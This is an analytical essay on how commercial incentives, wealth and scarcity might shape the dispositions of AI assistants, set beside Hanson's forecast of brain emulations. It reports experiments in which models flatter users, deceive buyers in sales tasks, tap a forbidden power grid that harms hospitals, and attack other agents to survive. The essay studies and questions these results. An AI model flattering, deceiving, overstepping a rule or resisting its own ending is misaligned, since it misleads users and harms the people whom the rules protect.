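Business customers often have good reason to pay for accuracy. A bank that uses an assistant to check contracts loses money if the assistant agrees with a mistake, and it can compare the answers with its own records. This resembles the accuracy market in the arithmetic experiment, where wrong answers bankrupted agents. But a business that uses an assistant to write advertisements has less reason to care if its claims mislead people. As El and Zou point out, deception usually harms the public, and companies pay only if a court or regulator holds them liable. Business customers may therefore favour models that are honest with them and persuasive with everyone else.

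Concern for its reputation restrained OpenAI in April 2025 because the flattery was so obvious. Milder flattery could escape notice, and customers who mistake agreement for impartiality won't complain or leave. Participants in Cheng's experiments often called the sycophantic assistant "objective", "fair" or "honest", and telling people that a reply came from an AI didn't protect their judgement from the flattery.

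Existing law covers some of the conduct in El and Zou's experiment. Section 5 of the United States Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive commercial practices, so a seller who made up the claim that a watch case was silicone could be liable. Flattery is harder to bring under this law, because a reply that encourages a user to blame a friend need not contain a false statement. Cheng and colleagues describe sycophancy as an unregulated harm and propose that regulators require tests of a model's behaviour before release. Courts may act on the most serious cases. Families of teenagers who died by suicide have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, a company whose users talk with fictional characters, over what the chatbots said to their children. Such lawsuits give companies a strong reason to prevent disasters but less reason to prevent small harms to many users.

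Developers have also written limits into their specifications. The Model Spec discourages sycophancy and says OpenAI doesn't want models to treat its revenue as a goal in itself. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude to value the company's commercial success for its own sake, and that it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is.

These passages restrict what a model should aim for, but they would not by themselves have prevented the GPT-4o update. A model can become sycophantic without aiming for revenue if it receives higher rewards for answers that please users. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but nobody at OpenAI had turned that passage into a test that could stop a release. Written limits probably work best when they also apply to the people who choose the reward signals.

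### Subscriptions, advertising and companions

How a company charges affects which traits it has reason to encourage in its AI assistant. With a flat monthly subscription, the company earns the same whether a customer asks three questions or three hundred, and each answer costs it money to produce. It therefore wants customers to keep paying but doesn't necessarily want long conversations. Many business customers pay for the amount of text a model reads and writes, so the company could profit from wordy answers, though a customer who notices can switch to a cheaper model.

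Advertising earns more when people spend more time with a product and buy what it advertises. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026 and said they would not influence its answers. Anthropic said Claude would remain free of advertising. Advertisers would presumably value an assistant that kept people talking and spoke well of their products. El and Zou's sales experiment is the closest evidence of how such incentives could affect an assistant, but their models received explicit instructions to sell. Showing that advertising had changed an assistant's dispositions would require comparing its advice on sponsored and unsponsored products over several releases.

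Companion products, whose users talk with an artificial friend or partner, depend even more directly on attachment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. The analysis adjusted for possible differences between people who dropped out and those who stayed, but it's still possible that people turned to companions because their lives were getting worse.

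Of the 439, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. A company that trains on its current users' ratings gets no more ratings from people who left because they found the product unhealthy, while the most attached users go on rating it. The ratings could therefore improve from year to year even if the product was getting worse for the average person who tried it.

Using a product can also change what people want from it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The conversations shifted their preferences toward emotional support from AI, even among people who had not chosen it. A developer that trains on its customers' preferences may therefore be reinforcing a preference that its previous model helped to create, much as the parents in Doepke and Zilibotti's model pass on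 patience that they partly learned themselves.

### Whose livelihood the dispositions serve

The commercial feedback channel partly meets the definition of an economy-value link. Economic pressure does change the dispositions of AI systems, and in the GPT-4o case the steps can be identified. But in the human case, the people whose values changed were the ones making the living. A farmer who learned thrift was more likely to get through the winter, whereas OpenAI, not GPT-4o, stood to gain or lose when the model flattered its users.

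In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson suggests that if customers care whether an AI has conscious experiences, companies will sell AIs that give that impression, and that the easiest way to give it may be to make the experiences real. The sycophancy studies suggest that giving an impression can be much easier than making it true. People preferred the assistant that made them feel understood, and agreeing with them was enough to produce that feeling. In Cheng's experiments, the sycophantic assistant was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Customers may therefore reward what looks like sympathy when the model only tends to agree with them.

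O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that developing advanced AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would train it to pursue exponential growth as a goal. The evidence on assistants doesn't support so direct a link. OpenAI rewarded its model for pleasing people, which may well have served the company's growth, but nothing suggests that the model adopted growth as a goal. They argue more persuasively that competition and profit pull developers away from safety, and they propose changing how companies are run and treating AI as a shared resource. If an assistant's dispositions follow its seller's interests, reforms that change those interests should change the assistant too.

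That makes the link faster and less stable than any Morris describes. Farming values took centuries to form and lasted as long as people depended on farming. An assistant's manner could change within a few months because its maker began to sell advertising, while the rest of the economy stayed the same. Two companies in the same country could also produce assistants with different dispositions if one sold companionship and the other sold contract review. To predict how either assistant would behave, a forecaster would need to know who pays for it, what they pay for, and whether the company tests for faults that customers like.

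## The economic preferences of language models under scarcity and wealth

Customers and revenue change an AI assistant only through its developer, who has to retrain it or write new instructions. Wealth can change people directly, and in Hanson's account of the modern period, those who grow rich drift toward forager attitudes because human minds respond to wealth that way. A language model might have picked up a similar response from human writing. If so, an agent with the same weights would behave differently when its account was nearly empty than when it was full, and a change in the economy could alter what agents do without any retraining.

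To find out whether a language model's economic preferences depend on its circumstances, researchers have to measure the preferences, change the circumstances, and measure again. Much of the most careful recent work only measures the preferences, without changing the circumstances.

### How to measure a preference

Economists infer people's preferences from their choices, and researchers do the same with language models. In a forced choice, the prompt requires the model to pick one of two or more options. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), for instance, asks models to choose between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. A single answer reveals little, because models pick their words partly at random, but repeating the question 20 times shows how strongly the model favors one option.

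Researchers who have a model's weights don't need the repetition. A model's probabilities for the next word come from a set of scores, one for each word it could write. If the options are A and B, with scores u_A and u_B, the odds of answering A rather than B are

exp((u_A − u_B)/τ),

where τ, the temperature, is a setting that controls how random the answers are. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 1 between the scores makes A about 2.7 times as likely as B, and a gap of 3 makes it about 20 times as likely. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this rule is identical to a standard economic model in which people choose the option with the highest utility, subject to random disturbances. With people, economists have to estimate the utilities. With an open model, they can read off the scores that play the same part.

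A tendency in the scores is a stable preference only if it is coherent. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a small fee for each swap and could keep trading until they ran out of money. The preference also should not change with the order of the options or when a third option that nobody would want is added.

### Twelve models as investors

In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investment portfolios. The prompts described portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, which measures how far returns tend to stray from the expected return. The models had to answer with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster read the scores of the seven open models and questioned the five proprietary ones repeatedly, asking 20 times about each pair used to estimate attitudes to risk. They also ran six tests of rational choice, each scored from 0 to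 1.

| Test | What a coherent chooser does | Scores across the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers only with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Gives two identical portfolios the same probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
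| Continuity | Passes through a point of indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models responded sensibly to the numbers and rarely contradicted themselves, but the layout of the question affected their choices. On the reflexivity test, which offered two identical portfolios, half of the models scored below 0.01, meaning they chose the same letter almost every time. To remove this bias from the other results, Buchanan and Foster presented each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and combined the two answers.

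The order in which the portfolios were presented mattered only when the choice was close. In the seven open models, position never decided the answer when one portfolio was better on both return and risk (0 of 1,260 comparisons). It decided 14 per cent of choices that traded return against risk, and 42 per cent of those between portfolios designed to be equally attractive. Having four of the models reason in writing before they answered did not help, as the bias grew severalfold in three of them and reversed direction in the fourth.

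Adding a worthless third option also shifted the odds between the original two. On that test, a score of 0.5 for a single comparison means the extra option multiplied or divided those odds by three, and five of the twelve models averaged below 0.5. The models' rankings changed less than the strength of their preferences did. Still, a seller might sway a nearly undecided AI buyer by listing a bad offer that nobody was supposed to take.

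#### How much risk the models accept

To estimate attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assumed that a model values a portfolio at

V = μ − βR, with R = σ² + μ²,

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. A positive β means that the model dislikes risk. Suppose one portfolio returns 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, so that R is 136, and another returns 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 30, so that R is 1,000. At GPT-4o's β of 0.007, the portfolios are worth about 5.0 and 3.0. At Claude 4.5 Haiku's β of 0.004, they are worth about 5.5 and 6.0. Given how strongly each model responds to such differences, GPT-4o should choose the safer portfolio roughly 70 per cent of the time and Haiku a little less than half the time.

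Every model was averse to risk. Buchanan and Foster repeated the test on the open models with two other wordings, a compact list and a set of neutral sentences. The table gives the estimates of β.

| Model | Developer | Main wording | Compact list | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | Mistral AI | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
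| Gemma 2 9B | Google | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.007 | – | – |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.005 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 0.004 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 0.004 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Google | 0.004 | – | – |
| Qwen3 14B | Alibaba | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
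| Qwen3 8B | Alibaba | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |

Buchanan and Foster conclude that risk aversion varies across the major laboratories, by a factor of nearly four in the main wording. But models from the same laboratory also differ: Gemma 2 is much more cautious than Gemma 4, and GPT-4o is more cautious than its smaller version. For two of the models, the wording mattered more than the choice of laboratory. Llama 3.1 8B went from the second most cautious model in the table to almost indifferent to risk when the same numbers appeared as a compact list. Llama and Ministral responded most weakly to the portfolios' numbers in the main test, which may be why their estimates are so unstable. The other open models kept roughly the same attitude to risk under all three wordings, so it is reasonable to say they have a disposition, at least in choosing portfolios.

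#### Installing an attitude

Buchanan and Foster then trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B to be nearly indifferent to risk (β = 0.0001) and another to be more cautious (β = 0.0045). For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the gap in scores that the chosen β implied and adjusted the model's weights until its own gap was close to the target. In additional training, they penalised the model for responding to the order of the options or to a worthless third option.

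On pairs that were not in the training data, the results for the two versions were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster state that both targets fall within their 95 per cent confidence intervals, but the targets are about four of their reported standard errors away from these results. The differences are too small to matter to an investor. Both versions also became almost indifferent to the order of identical options.

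A company can therefore train an investment agent to be bold or timid, whatever attitude the model started with, much as a breeder selects for a single trait. The experiment tested only portfolio choices, though, so an agent trained to be bold with investments might still be timid when negotiating a contract.

The prompts don't specify how much money the investor has. Returns appear as percentages, and the wealth they apply to never varies. Buchanan and Foster therefore measured the models' default preferences, not how those preferences respond to economic conditions. A model with a β of 0.004 might or might not become more cautious if told that the money was a family's last savings.

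### Patience and losses

Researchers can measure patience in a similar way. Psychologists often describe people's impatience with the formula

V = r/(1 + kt),

where r is a reward, t the delay in days and k a measure of impatience. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, estimated k at less than 0.005 for language models, compared with about 0.013 for people. At 0.013, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today. At 0.003, it is worth about $92.

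They also looked for the source of this patience inside Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In one method, they copied the internal activity from one run of the model into another to see whether its choice changed. Several such methods pointed to the upper half of the model's layers, and a simple classifier using the activity in one of those layers distinguished short-term from long-term preferences with 99 per cent accuracy. When they added a fixed pattern to the activity in a nearby layer, the odds of a long-term answer rose by a factor of about 3.4. Adding the pattern at a somewhat higher strength degraded the model's writing.

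Patience can be located inside this model and increased or decreased from outside, but that does not make it coherent. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered the model $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years that only the smaller sum could meet. The model chose the larger sum 47 to 53 per cent of the time, and its choice depended on the position of the options, not the amounts. Of the 30 models tested, only the leading proprietary ones answered at least 95 per cent correctly, and the smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

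Research has also found that language models treat losses differently from people. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. The classic estimate of this loss aversion is 2.25. Ignoring the theory's other refinements, this means a person wants a chance of winning about £22.50 before accepting an equal chance of losing £10. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) fitted the theory to models' choices between gambles and sure amounts and got estimates ranging from 0.88 to 1.59. Most of the models chose the option with the higher average payoff.

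Marks and Vollberg also had models rate how good or bad each outcome would feel. When a model saw one outcome at a time, it usually rated a gain as more intense than an equal loss, the reverse of loss aversion. When two of the models rated many outcomes together, their ratings were almost proportional to the amounts of money, and the bias toward gains vanished or reversed. The ratings didn't reliably explain the models' choices any better than the amounts did. So a model might say it would feel desperate with an empty account but make the same choices as it would with a full one.

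Both groups varied the options and the way they asked about them, rather than the circumstances of the chooser.

### What a response to wealth would look like

Economists often describe the effect of wealth on risk with constant relative risk aversion. A person with wealth w and a coefficient of 2 gets a utility of −1/w. Suppose this person faces an even chance of winning or losing 50. With a wealth of 100, the gamble leads to 150 or 50, and the expected utility is

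−½(1/150 + 1/50) = −1/75.

A guaranteed wealth of 75 gives the same utility, so the gamble costs the person 25. With a wealth of 10,000, the equivalent guaranteed wealth is 9,999.75, so the gamble costs only 0.25. In general, an even gamble of size h costs h²/w, so for a given h the cost is inversely proportional to wealth.

The same formula describes the person when rich and when poor, so their tastes haven't changed, but their behavior changes a lot. If the gamble offered a gain of 60 against a loss of 50, the person would refuse it when poor and accept it when rich. They would still put the same share of their wealth into a given investment in both cases, which helps to distinguish this pattern from others.

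Some theories of human behaviour predict that poverty makes people more cautious, but prospect theory can predict the opposite. Poor people who compare their lives with the ones they expected may see themselves as having already lost, and people facing losses tend to gamble in the hope of recovering them. Either result in language models would therefore fit some theory of human behaviour. The size of the change and how it varies with wealth are more informative than its direction.

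*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) used constant relative risk aversion to compare simulated survey answers with real ones. ChatGPT 4o and o1-mini were more risk-averse than the people they were imitating, and their estimates differed between English and Chinese prompts. Experiments in which a model pretends to be rich or poor may have similar distortions.

### Models in the role of rich and poor people

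In one such experiment, Dubedy (*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, 2026) had GPT-4.1 play slot machines as a rich person with $10,000, a middle-income person with $500 or a poor person with $50. Each character played 150 sessions, on three machines with different odds. The rich character played an average of 1.1 rounds out of a maximum of 50, and the poor one played 37.4. The poor character's risk ratings were 4.15 standard deviations higher (Cohen's d; psychologists usually call 0.8 large). Its bets averaged 13.5 per cent of its starting balance, compared with 4.5 per cent for the middle-income character.

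Dubedy presents the results as an example of prospect theory. But the prompts also gave each character a goal. The rich one was to "preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk", and the poor one was to "take calculated risks to improve your financial situation". A model that ignored the balances and followed these goals would produce the same pattern. Dubedy acknowledges that the goals differ and replies that nothing in the prompt specified 37 rounds. That is true, but a model following a general instruction to take risks would still have to choose how many rounds to play. The poor character's ratings of the risk also hardly changed from one round to the next, which fits a model playing a role better than one responding to its situation.

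Constant relative risk aversion doesn't fit the results either. One of the machines paid out, on average, exactly what it took in, and an agent with that preference would not play it at any level of wealth.

*Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) suggests the opposite. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta filled in questionnaires in the role of different investors, and all three scored notably higher on risk appetite as the investor's wealth rose. The two studies may disagree because the models drew on different kinds of writing. The usual financial advice is that the wealthy can afford to take risks, while casino stories often feature people betting their last fifty dollars.

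### Agents that run short

Other researchers have reduced an agent's resources without telling it to be poor. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play poker and recorded how often each voluntarily entered a hand and how often it raised the bet before the shared cards appeared. With 1,000 chips each, GPT-5.4 entered about 45 per cent of hands, while the most cautious models entered about 18 to 23 per cent.

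When Rong and colleagues cut one player's stack to 500 or 100 chips, most models entered fewer hands and raised less often. GPT-5.4 kept entering hands but raised less at 100 chips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed. These results appear mainly in a chart and come from ten blocks of 100 hands per condition, so the direction of the changes is clearer than their size. In a separate test, the researchers raised the compulsory bets for everyone from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200. The share of hands Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered fell by about 4.75 percentage points with each step, while Gemini's share stayed the same.

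Of these experiments, this one best separates scarcity from words about scarcity, since nothing in the prompt described hardship. But the prompt told every model to account for its "effective stack", the number of chips at stake. A short stack also changes what good play is, because a hand that only occasionally wins a large pot isn't worth playing when there are few chips to win. The models may have become more cautious because they understood poker, without any change in their attitude to risk.

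*The Energy Society* (2026) gives another reason why behavior can change under scarcity. Agents in this simulation earned energy from jobs and spent it on deciding what to do. When the number of jobs per round fell from 12 to 6, two agents in the cooperative version became more efficient. They spent less energy on deciding, perhaps because a shorter list made the good jobs easier to spot.

#### Breaking a rule to survive

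Scarcity can also test whether agents keep to rules. In Mohammadi and Yavari's *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), groups of four agents running on the same model had to survive for 13 turns, each of which used up a unit of power. They could draw on a shared battery, give power to one another, or tap a grid that supplied human hospitals and homes. The agents were told tapping the grid was forbidden and harmed people. When power was scarce, everyone could have survived by taking 2.5 units each from the battery, and when it was plentiful, the agents started with enough to last all 13 turns.

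In 570 runs across 11 models, scarcity substantially increased violations in nearly half the models. Agents almost never gave power away. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini Flash 1.5 8B almost never tapped the grid, whatever the supply, while some other models tapped it heavily even when they didn't need to, as many as 36 times in a run. The model therefore mattered at least as much as the conditions, as in the donor game, where the same rules led different models in opposite directions.

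Scarcity could have raised violations without changing what any model cared about. The agents' assigned goal was survival, and the grid helped them survive mainly when power was short. An agent that gave fixed weights to the goal and the rule would therefore break the rule more often in the hungry condition.

Mohammadi and Yavari also tried a system that tracked guilt and satisfaction as two numbers and described them to the agent in words when they grew large. It cut violations by up to 54 per cent. A few sentences in the prompt could offset much of the effect of scarcity, which suggests that the models' conduct in this game depended more on the text they were given than on need.

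Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, did not give their agents a goal of survival. The agents lived on a grid, gathered energy and disappeared when they ran out. In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no way to get more from the grid. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash did so in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials.

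When the prompt presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent and Gemini Flash's to zero, while Gemini Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. Every figure is a multiple of one sixth, so there were probably six trials in each condition. GPT-4o would then have gone from five attacks in six trials to one in six, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time if the wording had no effect. This is weak evidence that the wording mattered, and even weaker evidence of a survival instinct.

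In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure along a route through lethal poison. GPT-4o's compliance fell from 100 to 33 per cent, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Masumori and Ikegami interpret refusal as self-preservation. But the models that always complied travelled only about half as far as they did on a safe route, which suggests that the poison killed them on the way, so an agent that cared only about the treasure might also have stopped.

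### Three explanations for a shift

A model may behave differently after a prompt describes scarcity or wealth for at least three reasons. It may have wealth-dependent preferences, meaning that its weights contain a tendency that real scarcity triggers, as in the formula for risk aversion. It may be playing a role, writing what a poor gambler or a rich investor does in its training data. Or it may be following hints about what the writer of the prompt wants.

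The slot-machine study is the clearest case where hints could explain the whole result, because the prompt stated the goal. Role-playing is a more plausible explanation for the investor questionnaire results. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), prompts that altered GPT-4o's personality traits made it more cautious or more reckless without any mention of money troubles. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) proposes that models acquire human biases about risk along with human language, since framing effects varied with the scenario.

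Models don't follow every instruction, however. Most of those in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) still favoured quick rewards when the prompt told them to think about the future, and DeepSeek-reasoner was one of two exceptions. Models also respond to unintended cues. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured how much money a model would accept for an inconvenience, and found that changing the language of the prompt raised the sum by as much as two orders of magnitude. Differences in the cost of living don't clearly explain the pattern.

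An experiment could separate the explanations by independently varying an agent's balance, the character it is given, and its instructions about risk. The agent might have 100 or 10,000 units of money, be described as a struggling tenant or an heiress, and be told to play safe or take chances, which makes eight versions of the prompt. In each one, it can accept or refuse an even chance of winning 60 units or losing 50. If its answers change with the balance, even when it is described as an heiress with only 100 units left, that is evidence for wealth-dependent preferences. If they change with the description, the model is role-playing, and if they change with the instruction, it is responding to a cue about risk. The researchers would also have to reverse the order of the options and try several wordings, since either can change a model's apparent attitude to risk.

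More levels of wealth would make the test sharper, because the cost of a gamble should then fall steadily as the balance grows. A model playing a part would more likely behave one way as a poor character and another as a rich one, without the steady decline. However, the formula is in economics textbooks, so a capable model could produce the decline by calculation. A better test would let the agent earn and spend over a long task, place the gambles among its ordinary decisions, and never comment on its balance. An invented currency would also help, because few texts describe how people behave when they are running out of it.

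As another check, researchers could use Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuning procedure to give a model a fixed attitude to risk, then make it rich or poor. If a description of poverty still changed its choices but an actual shortage did not, role-playing would be the likely cause, and a company could probably avoid the shift by leaving life stories out of its prompts.

Hanson claims that poverty made people more accepting of authority, harder on themselves and readier to conform, and that wealth reversed this. The experiments with gamblers, poker players and starving agents measured risk-taking, rule-breaking and sharing, so even a clear result about risk would cover only a small part of his claim. In the study with the forbidden grid, scarcity made many agents less obedient, but they had no neighbours to shame them, which is how Hanson thinks poverty kept farmers obedient. A closer test would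 put rich and poor agents under the same supervisor and record how often each questions an order.

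## Brain emulations and trained models compared

Hanson's account of poverty assumes minds that respond to hardship as people do. A brain emulation, or em, would respond that way because it would be a working copy of a particular person's brain, but it is uncertain whether language models do. Hanson built his most detailed forecast around ems, and comparing them with trained models can show how much of that forecast depends on copying a whole human mind.

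### The em economy

To make an em, engineers would scan a brain finely enough to record which cells connect to which. They would combine the scan with models of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Hanson (2016) argues in *The Age of Em* that the result would have the same mental habits and style as the original person. In a talk of the same name, he adds that someone would have to convince a new em that it was an em, since its last memory would be of being human.

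Nobody would need to understand the brain to emulate it. A programmer can move an old program to a new computer by writing software that imitates the old machine, without knowing how the program works. Similarly, Hanson assumes in his talk that owners could switch an em on or off, copy it, erase it, and run it faster or slower, but couldn't combine one person's music with another's memories.

Copying would drive wages down. The number of ems could grow as fast as factories build hardware, whereas human populations grow only as fast as people raise children. As long as an em earns more than its hardware costs, someone can profit from making another copy, and each extra worker lowers the wage. Suppose the first ems earn 16 times their hardware cost, and the wage halves whenever their number quadruples while the rest of the economy stays the same. The wage would fall to the hardware cost after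 eight doublings, when there are 256 times as many ems. A human population that doubled every 25 years would take 200 years to grow that much. Ems would take eight months if they doubled every month, the rate Hanson assumes for the whole em economy.

Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its upkeep once engineers have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful ways to adjust their minds. Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's who rejects much of the forecast, accepts this part. He writes in Econlib that Malthus's model, in which population grows until wages reach subsistence, would apply if people could copy minds like software. Governments could keep wages up by limiting copying, but Hanson thinks this would require a strong world authority able to inspect everyone's computers.

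Hanson expects employers to copy the best workers they can find, so that most wages go to about 1,000 clans, each made up of all the copies of one original person. Based on the traits that go with productivity today, he predicts that ems would tend to be married, religious, conscientious, agreeable and at their best in the morning. They might work 12 hours a day. Because they would be poor, he expects them to value honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work more than people in rich countries do now, and sharing, travel, leisure and variety less. He suggested on Overcoming Bias that religious ems might more readily accept deletion when a better version of them came along, though a reader replied that they might instead worry about damnation.

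### The four routes after copying

Ems would keep the direct response to wealth and poverty because engineers copied the brain that produces it, but it's less clear what would trigger it. Hanson's ems live in beautiful virtual surroundings and need never be hungry, ill or dirty, because these comforts cost very little to simulate. They are poor in the sense that hardware takes nearly everything they earn. Peter McCluskey, an investor who reviewed Hanson's book in *Book review*, thinks one could just as well call them rich people with high living expenses. In a comment under the review, someone who appears to be Hanson guesses that wages would typically be 10 per cent above subsistence. Ems would turn to farmer ways if people do so because money is short, but they might not if people do so because they fear hunger or need their neighbours' help in a bad winter.

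Ems would also have less to fear than farmers did. An em that lost its job could retire by running more slowly, and at 1 per cent of its working speed it would cost about 1 per cent as much to run. Hanson expects ems to see the end of a short-lived copy as more like forgetting a party than dying. Both conditions would make ems' lives more bearable, but would weaken the fear-based enforcement that he thinks could lead them to adopt farmer-style norms.

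Cultural transmission would change more, because childhood would become rare. An employer could train one em at great expense and then make thousands of copies. In Doepke and Zilibotti's model, parents teach patience to children who will need it, whereas an em employer would copy an adult who was already patient. Young ems could still learn from older copies of themselves, who would be doing the same jobs and could tell them how their marriages had turned out. The first ems would be copies of people at the peak of their careers, who formed their values in an industrial economy. Em norms would have to take hold in these adults, whereas farming norms were instilled in many generations of children. Hanson thinks that minds become less flexible with experience, and he expects most ems to have a subjective age of 50 or more.

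Norms might be enforced more strongly among ems than in a village. Employers would copy whole teams, whose members would work together and end or retire together. Clans would negotiate wages, borrow money and accept legal liability for their members, so an em that cheated would damage its whole clan's reputation. In *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), a book chapter, Hanson predicts that ems would identify with their team more than with their own personality and abilities. The threat of exclusion could therefore influence them even if they did not fear hunger.

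Copying would also replace birth. An em starts with all of the original's memories and habits, so the transmission part of Price's equation is zero at first and grows only as copies gain different experiences. Selection could then act within months, even on attitudes that no human economy has rewarded. Hanson's main example is the spur, a copy that an em makes for a short task, often about an hour long, and that ends when the task is done. A spur that believed it was about to die would probably work badly, so employers would favour ems that didn't see ending as death. Hanson expects this attitude to spread because it helps ems get along in their world, whether or not it is philosophically correct.

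Much of the resemblance to farmers could come from employers' choices alone. If they copied hard-working religious people, the em population would be hard-working and religious from the start, before poverty had changed anyone. The forecast would then depend mostly on which traits employers looked for.

### Caplan's docile workers

Caplan thinks companies would look for obedience when choosing whose brains to emulate. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he observes that Hanson predicts the behaviour of brain emulations ("ems") from what people typically do, while also expecting companies to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. He asks why they wouldn't choose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". In a shorter assessment, *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he says that predictions about ems' love lives and religion would then be silly, and that ems would differ only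 modestly from other AI systems.

Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em* that human workers have already varied a great deal. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and people today accept more ranking and domination at work than most foragers or farmers would have. Historians still use their knowledge of people today to understand people in the past, so he thinks the same method should work for somewhat more submissive ems.

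He also challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged 80 per cent of the claims wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson sets aside four claims that he thinks Caplan misread or didn't really judge, and counts 12 disagreements among the other 19. Six of the 12 came from Caplan's belief that ems would be robot-like. On Hanson's count, most of the book's claims would survive even if ems were docile. But the six include claims about how ems form groups, disagree and express personality, so docility makes a large difference to a forecast about em values, though little to one about em cities.

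The two economists also disagree about what makes workers productive. Hanson knows no highly productive people who are robot-like, and found no research suggesting that such workers, or tortured slaves, do best in modern jobs. In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan objects that the research covers workers who are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists quickly produced a bomb under threat of death. He adds in *Robin's Turing Test* that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners needn't spend resources frightening them, and that he expects people to feel no more sympathy for ems than for video game characters.

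Hanson replies in *Caplan Debate Status* that scanning would at first destroy the brain, so unless people were killed for their scans, the first ems would have to be volunteers who expected decent treatment. He adds that owning an em would bring little profit if a free one worked for barely more than its hardware cost. The argument about profit is stronger, because a volunteer's expectations don't bind whoever later holds the copies. In his talk, Hanson conceded that there could be surprises.

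Even if no em were a slave, employers could still prefer obedient ones. How far this would change the population depends on how closely docility goes with whatever employers select for. Suppose they copy the 1,000 most productive of 8 billion people, and both traits follow a normal distribution. The chosen people would be about 5.3 standard deviations above the average in productivity. If the correlation between productivity and docility were 0.3, they would also be about

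0.3 × 5.3 ≈ 1.6

standard deviations above the average in docility, which would make a typical em more docile than roughly 19 people in 20. With a correlation of zero, ems would be no more docile than anyone else, and with one of −0.1 they would be slightly less so. Real traits may not follow the normal curve so far from the average, and employers couldn't test everyone on Earth, but even a weak correlation would matter under selection this strong.

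Hanson's evidence about outstanding workers suggests that the correlation is low or negative in jobs that require initiative. Caplan's argument is about profit, which also depends on how much a worker costs to manage. Docility would probably be most profitable in routine work, where a supervisor can specify the task and check the result. Hanson partly agrees. He expects ems to flatter their bosses more and criticise them less than workers do now, but also to ask more directly for what they want.

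### Editing ems

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, worries more about what would happen to ems after copying. In *Book Review* (2016), he says engineers could give an em the equivalent of a drug in a single region of its brain, without side effects in a body. They could test each change on thousands of copies and restore any copies that went wrong. He expects employers to suppress sexual desire and keep workers on permanent simulated stimulants. An employer that also controlled an em's reward centre would have more power over it than any slave owner had. Such workers might never think, or want to think, about anything except their task, and Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between them and machines.

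In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson responds that most human behaviour evolved because it was useful, so employers would do better to adapt it than to remove it. He says workers who take breaks get more done, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and people who build relationships at work often outdo those who attend only to their immediate tasks. He adds that an em economy would want to copy people like Alexander, who combined a demanding job with writing long essays, more or less unchanged.

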